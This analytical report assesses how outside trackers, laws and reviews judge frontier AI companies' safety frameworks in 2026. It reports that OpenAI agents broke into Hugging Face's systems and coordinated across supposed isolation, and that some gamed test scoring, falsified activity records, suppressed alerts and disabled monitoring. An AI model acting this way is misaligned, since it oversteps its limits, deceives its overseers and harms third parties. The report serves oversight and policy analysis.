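Suppose Anthropic finds it cannot keep the risks of a new model at an acceptable level, but releases it anyway and publishes a Risk Report admitting this. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the release would have been a breach unless the company could invoke its exception for competitors. Under version 3.0, releasing the same model, with the same risks, could be fully compliant as long as the existing protections stayed in place, because Anthropic now promises to publish the report but no longer promises to pause.

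A tracker that scores companies against the old text of their promises will detect this, but it penalises companies for having made promises. DeepSeek has never published a framework, so it could do the same thing without breaking a promise. Keeping an old promise can also do harm. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. Holding the company to three months might have made its testing worse.

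Scoring a company against its current text is fairer in one respect, since a company can only follow the rules it has now, but it also lets the company raise its score by promising less. Some companies have two texts, and could follow the weaker one fully while ignoring the other. Anthropic has a main policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher criticises the compliance framework for defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI likewise has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes alongside its Preparedness Framework.

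A company can't change a fixed outside standard, such as SaferAI's criteria, by rewriting its own policy. Scores stay comparable between companies and over time, so this kind of standard is the best choice for judging whether a company's plans are good enough. But it doesn't track broken promises, and dropping an important promise can have little effect on the total score. The Seoul commitments are also a fixed text, but they allow a company to revise its policy if it explains the changes publicly, as Anthropic did.

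The most informative record would combine these approaches. A tracker could judge each action by the policy text in force that day, list every promise the company has since removed or added, and keep a separate score against a fixed standard. This takes a lot of work when a policy changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. Not all the revisions weaken the policy. Version 3.2, for example, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A tracker can reconstruct this history because Anthropic keeps its old versions online and describes what changed.

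### Did the scores anticipate the incidents of 2026?

If scores reflect how well companies control extreme risks, they should give some warning of where things will go wrong. Incidents in the summer of 2026 provided an early test. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI investigated and confirmed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For an internal test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found that its models had also breached real systems during tests.

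These incidents were far from catastrophic, but the models acted outside the limits their developers had set. That makes them more direct evidence about the risk of losing control than most of what trackers have.

The scores were a poor guide to which companies would have such an incident. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both had one, received the two highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's July index, and OpenAI came first for assessing risks. OpenAI also had SaferAI's best score for measures against loss of control.

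The absolute scores did better, since even SaferAI's best score for those measures was low and AI Lab Watch had given no company more than 8% for preventing scheming. These trackers were right that no company had shown it was ready, but they had said so about nearly every company, so they could not have predicted which one would have a problem or when.

Differences in model capability also complicate the comparison. Only a developer whose models are good at hacking can have this kind of accident, and the companies with the best models are mostly those with the highest safety scores. A low-ranked company might have had no incident because its models weren't capable of causing one. A fair test would compare companies with equally capable models, but there are too few of them to do this properly.

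Particular statements in the companies' documents were more informative than any total. OpenAI's 2025 framework described almost exactly this danger, a model able to get past the restrictions and monitoring around it. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card, from February 2026, revealed that OpenAI reviewed internal activity only afterwards. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, through standard software, and the description doesn't mention models undergoing tests. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence stops in early June, recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use began.

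After the incident, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Even a careful reader could not have learned in February that the situation was this bad. OpenAI has since said that it monitors Astra, an upcoming model, whenever it acts on its own, including during training and testing. It says the monitors can alert a security team to interrupt risky activity. The Next Web reports that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing power, which may help explain why OpenAI didn't have it earlier.

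These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The same system card reports that monitoring suggested GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency toward misalignment, and companies admit to many weaknesses that never lead to an accident. Still, a tracker could have based an indicator on the relevant admission, for example whether a company monitors its most capable models in real time during internal tests. OpenAI would have struggled to meet that indicator on the public record.

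### The incident and OpenAI's own rules

The incident reopened the argument about whether OpenAI was following its framework. If a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model seemed to have reached this level, and Johnston cited how long it had operated independently. Under the framework, however, OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it had not yet announced a decision.

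In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company paused two weeks of training meant to prepare its models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Axios adds that OpenAI would keep much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity paused until it met a tougher security standard.

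OpenAI chose to stop expensive work when no law required it to, which suggests that pause commitments aren't worthless. But it stopped only some of its development, and its rule calls for a halt once a model is Critical. The rule doesn't specify how to treat a model that only *may* have reached that threshold, so it's unclear whether the partial pause was enough. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it announced the rewrite only once it had evidence that one might already be Critical.

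The incident also gives the February dispute more weight. OpenAI had argued that it needed misalignment safeguards only for models that were both good at hacking and able to work autonomously for long periods. Five months later, its models broke into another company's systems during a test. This shows how quickly a condition that seemed to exempt one model from the safeguards could stop exempting later ones. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because the incident involved different and more capable models.

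### When honesty lowers a company's standing

A company that looks for problems and reports them will have a longer public list of failures than one that doesn't. The chance that the public hears about an incident from the company is the chance that one happens, times the chance that the company notices it, times the chance that the company then discloses it. If a careful company has a 20% chance of an incident in a given year, notices 90% of its incidents and discloses 90% of those, the public has about a 16% chance of hearing about one from the company. If a careless company has a 40% chance of an incident but notices only 30% and discloses 30% of those, the chance is less than 4%. In this invented example, the careless company is twice as likely to have an incident, but the careful company is more than four times as likely to report one.

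When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had left some basic techniques out of certain tests, and had departed from the letter of its policy in two other ways. It judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. A tracker that only counted admitted breaches would have recorded four for Anthropic and none for a company that never checked its own compliance.

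This defence fits Anthropic's 2026 disclosures better than OpenAI's. Anthropic identified its own breaches after OpenAI's became public, and it could probably have kept quiet about them for some time. If trackers marked it down heavily for disclosing them, other companies would learn not to look for their own. OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in and for describing those models. But Hugging Face had detected, contained and disclosed the attack before OpenAI publicly took responsibility, so unusual vigilance doesn't explain why OpenAI's record looks worse.

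Trackers could record who discovered an incident and how soon the company reported it, separately from how serious it was. Anthropic would do fairly well on discovery. OpenAI would do poorly on discovery but better on reporting, since it published its findings about a week after Hugging Face's announcement.

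## Laws and inside reviews that add evidence

After the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders depended on OpenAI for most of what they knew about events inside the company. Two newer kinds of evidence reduce this dependence. Some laws now require frontier AI companies to publish certain documents and send others to a regulator. A few companies have also let outside reviewers see internal records, usually on terms the company set.

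### What companies must publish, and what only regulators see

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and its Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act another way. As Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford explains in *Silent Revision* (2026), a signatory must keep a safety framework and reassess it at least every twelve months. It must send each update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

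The AI Office also receives notice of serious incidents and a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

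California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. A state office receives reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

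New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

| Law | What the public gets | What only the regulator gets | What outsiders still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and its updates, model reports, serious incidents | Most of the evidence behind the summaries |
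| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | The framework, a justification for material changes, a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Internal records showing whether the company follows its framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The framework | Safety incidents, periodic reports that can cover internal use | Internal records, as in California |
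| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The framework | Incident reports | Whether the company complies, at least until the audits begin |

Companies publish little about how they use models internally, which is one of the largest gaps in the public record. The private reports could cover this, but trackers won't see them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what such reports should contain. They recommend covering the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards, and who oversees all this.

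*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, criticises SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance and leaving enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting government bodies verify their claims. But it also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

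*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the July break-in. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it under that heading. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the law's definitions, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version leaves this to the legislature, on the advice of another state department.

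By late August, OpenAI wanted a stronger law. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed SB 53 before it passed.

### The first lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. California unfair competition claims can be based on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case. By that date, no one seems to have announced a fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

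The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

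Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. If this account is right, a state with legal powers to demand documents got much the same material as the trackers. Fifteen states had already called for more openness from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

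Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky. A law requiring all companies to report them would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer avoid the risk by keeping quiet.

### Do companies promise less once promises are enforceable?

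A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to make the framework vaguer, because vague wording makes a breach harder to prove. The expected cost of a promise is roughly the chance that the company breaks it, times the chance that a regulator can prove this, times the penalty. When OpenAI was accused of breaching SB 53 in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it defended itself partly by calling its own wording ambiguous.

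In California, the incentive is probably weaker than it sounds, because a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that the main duties cover. A lawsuit and the publicity around it would cost much more. The EU's fines are large enough to matter, but the Code also specifies more of what a framework must contain, which leaves companies less room to be vague.

Zhu's study offers the best evidence so far on how frameworks have changed. He collected the available public versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, he checked whether the company's own account of the revision would have told a reader about it. He calls the result the silent revision rate:

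silent revision rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 (30%) were not announced at all. Another 134 were only partly announced, meaning that the company named the type of commitment but not what happened to it, for example by saying only that "procedural commitments changed". Together, these 252 changes made up 64% of the total.

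Excluding new commitments, 75% of the changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Among revisions with an account of the changes, 70% of weakenings were unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but it replaced one that mentioned doubling the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024 with one that mentions only "historical rates".

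The 75% figure may make the trend look worse than it is. Companies also added 173 commitments, and if these count as changes, the weakened, removed and relocated ones make up just under half of the total. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened when it moves to a companion document, which is debatable if that document has legal force. Anthropic, for example, moved its promises about security audits into its Frontier Compliance Framework. But the share is still 75% when relocations are excluded.

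No clear evidence shows that the law caused the weakening. Among revisions that came with an account, the share of weakened commitments was 78% in the three completed before SB 53 took effect and 72% in the five completed afterwards. The silent revision rate rose from 60% to 67%. Zhu makes no causal claim from so few cases. A company could also have reworded its framework in late 2025 because it knew the law was coming, and that revision would be counted among those made before the law. Competition between companies could produce the same pattern without any law.

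Another weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human coder of the changes. The models that assisted him and checked the results were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, wrote some of the frameworks. The checks agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had announced them. He released the data, so others can repeat the coding.

Both legal regimes already require a company to explain changes to its framework, but a general statement is enough to comply. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. The old text has to stay available too. Anthropic's compliance framework itemises the changes across four versions, but nobody outside the company can check the list because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts.

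A second study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), found 1,394 model and dataset pages on Hugging Face that mentioned the EU AI Act. Of these, 1,128 contained short statements about who was responsible for complying, not how they complied. Most people who publish on Hugging Face are not frontier AI companies, and a developer can comply without naming the Act. Still, if a tracker gave credit for every statement of compliance, most of the credit would go to statements that contain very little information.

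### A compliance review, step by step

Regulators mostly see what companies send them. In a third-party compliance review, an outside reviewer with access to non-public information checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The review doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate, so a company with a weak one could pass easily. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to these reviews.

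A company might promise in its framework to monitor its most capable models during internal tests, and might want a reviewer to check that it does.

**Choosing the reviewer.** The company would probably start with one of the Big Four accounting firms, which have long experience of compliance work and of handling sensitive information. However, Homewood and colleagues rate these firms' AI expertise as low. Organisations that test AI models, such as METR, know the technology but had never carried out a compliance review. None of the six kinds of firm the researchers compared is strong on everything, so they suggest combining an accounting firm with AI specialists. They had some stake in the answer, since METR was among their own affiliations.

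Homewood and colleagues sort possible evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, might show that a monitoring team exists. Procedural sources, such as internal manuals, might show what the team should do when it gets an alert. In operational sources, such as staff interviews, an engineer might mention that the team doesn't cover test runs. Technical sources, such as system logs, could show whether anyone had monitored a given test. In this example, a reviewer who read only the first two tiers would pass a company that had broken a promise to monitor test runs.

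**Judging the findings.** A promise to "monitor" is hard to grade as written because it could mean anything from reading alerts within minutes to looking at logs a week later. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest translating each commitment into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For monitoring, one control might be that a named employee is on call during every test. Reviewers would usually check a random sample of controls, which saves money but can miss a lot. If three of fifty controls don't work and the reviewer checks ten, there is about an even chance of missing all three.

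A company could also have its processes graded on a maturity scale, from improvised to fully managed. The researchers think a compliance review doesn't need this, since one level is enough to define compliance.

**Reporting and responding.** The company can keep the review private, announce that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned corrections. It also decides whether a bad result will delay anything, such as a model release. Homewood and colleagues recommend settling this before the review, when the company doesn't yet know what a delay would cost. They suggest annual reviews for companies that can afford them.

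One proposal for outside reviews describes three packages. In the least demanding, an accounting firm reads structural documents, the review is publicly announced, and the company has no obligation to delay anything. The proposal describes this and the middle package as within reach of leading companies. The least demanding package might help a company get used to being reviewed, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it. A tracker should not give it the same credit as a review that included logs and interviews and published its findings.

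A review also creates work and risks for the company. Staff have to find documents and sit for interviews, lawyers have to supervise what information is shared outside the company, and some of this work is the same however small the company is. Employees may not speak candidly because they fear retaliation, or because a release would make their shares more valuable. The company may also worry that a written finding of noncompliance will be used against it in court. After the California lawsuit, that looks more likely than it did in 2025.

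As of May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews of their safety frameworks. OpenAI had made a narrower promise of outside audits of its security controls. Since then, neither Anthropic nor G42 seems to have published a full compliance review. Anthropic has added provisions for outside review of its Risk Reports, but those reviews focus more on its reasoning about danger than on whether staff followed the rules.

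### What METR found inside OpenAI

The closest public example of an inside review is an accident investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August.

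OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

This access let them answer questions they could not have answered from any system card. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. Agents also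 worked out how to falsify parts of their activity records, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it examined.

METR's evidence shows hundreds of agents cooperating on something their developer hadn't authorised, and some of them preparing to deceive whoever checked their work. A public report that a model had "escaped a test" would leave open the possibility of a single accident caused by one badly designed task.

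The investigation also shows how much a review's findings depend on who selects the evidence. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 records, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether this was enough, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR says the additional material led it to expand and revise its report significantly. Under the original plan, a fixed two-day visit, the reviewers would have had to publish the weaker version.

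Even so, METR couldn't say whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework or whether its repairs were good enough, because the seven questions they had agreed on didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to fix the problem. The questions also left out similar behaviour in training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI published its own account of these points, but METR did not see it in advance or check it. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it engaged the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings.

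METR relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, because many were millions of words long or more. The model had itself taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and sometimes made errors that took a while to catch. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but couldn't rule it out.

In July, shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR said that investigators need to be able to run all the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents if an investigation is to be thorough, according to The Decoder. METR had good access to OpenAI's records and staff, but no access to the main model or its training data.

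The friendly reviewer still learned far more from OpenAI than the attorney general says he did. OpenAI gave the reviewer more than a thousand unredacted records, while the state says its subpoena produced mostly public material. The comparison is not entirely fair, since OpenAI had more to fear from a prosecutor and only the state has described OpenAI's response to the subpoena. But it suggests that legal power doesn't automatically produce better evidence than cooperation does.

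### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

METR arrived two weeks after the attack ended. An evaluator who worked inside the company all year might have noticed the earlier warning signs. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to admitting them regardless of what its competitors did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this.

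How much evidence these pledges add will depend on their terms. An evaluator who saw only models close to release would have missed the July incident, because it mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Evaluators would also need to know whom they may warn, and whether they may say publicly that the company ignored them. Outsiders could check a pledge that named the evaluators and set out these terms. Until a company gives those details, a tracker should record its pledge as a promise and not as outside oversight.

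On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It might have an indirect legal effect, because laws against deceptive business practices can apply to public promises that a company doesn't intend to keep. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the companies' meeting with President Trump as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight.

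On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### Who pays, who decides and who is qualified

Reviewers who depend on a company for their income have a reason to be lenient. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies comply with their frameworks, and that a reviewer passes 95% of those that do. If the reviewer also passes 5% of the noncompliant companies, a company that passes has a 95% chance of being compliant. If the reviewer instead passes 30% of the noncompliant companies to keep them as clients, that chance falls to 76%. Readers who see only that a company passed can't tell whether the reviewer was strict or lenient.

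METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It still depends on companies, because it can do this work only if they let it in. METR acknowledges that it was conscious that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations. This is a strong argument for audits like those in Illinois, provided that companies can't simply replace an auditor they find too strict.

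OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR therefore stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is a good safeguard that takes little effort, because it tells readers whether the missing information would have changed the findings without revealing that information. It works only if the reviewer can also publish an unfavourable statement, so the contract should guarantee this before the work starts.

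Some secrecy is hard to avoid. A reviewer who learns how a company protects its model weights could leak that information or have it stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend supervised reading rooms, records of every file a reviewer opens, and splitting sensitive tasks between people. These precautions slow the reviewer down, and a company could use them as a pretext for obstructing a review.

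Finally, few people can do this work. The EU's Code generally expects independent outside testing of the riskiest models, but it exempts a company that has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Many qualified people also move between the companies, their reviewers and the state. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. One of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise but make it harder to find a reviewer who has never worked for the company under review and doesn't hope to.
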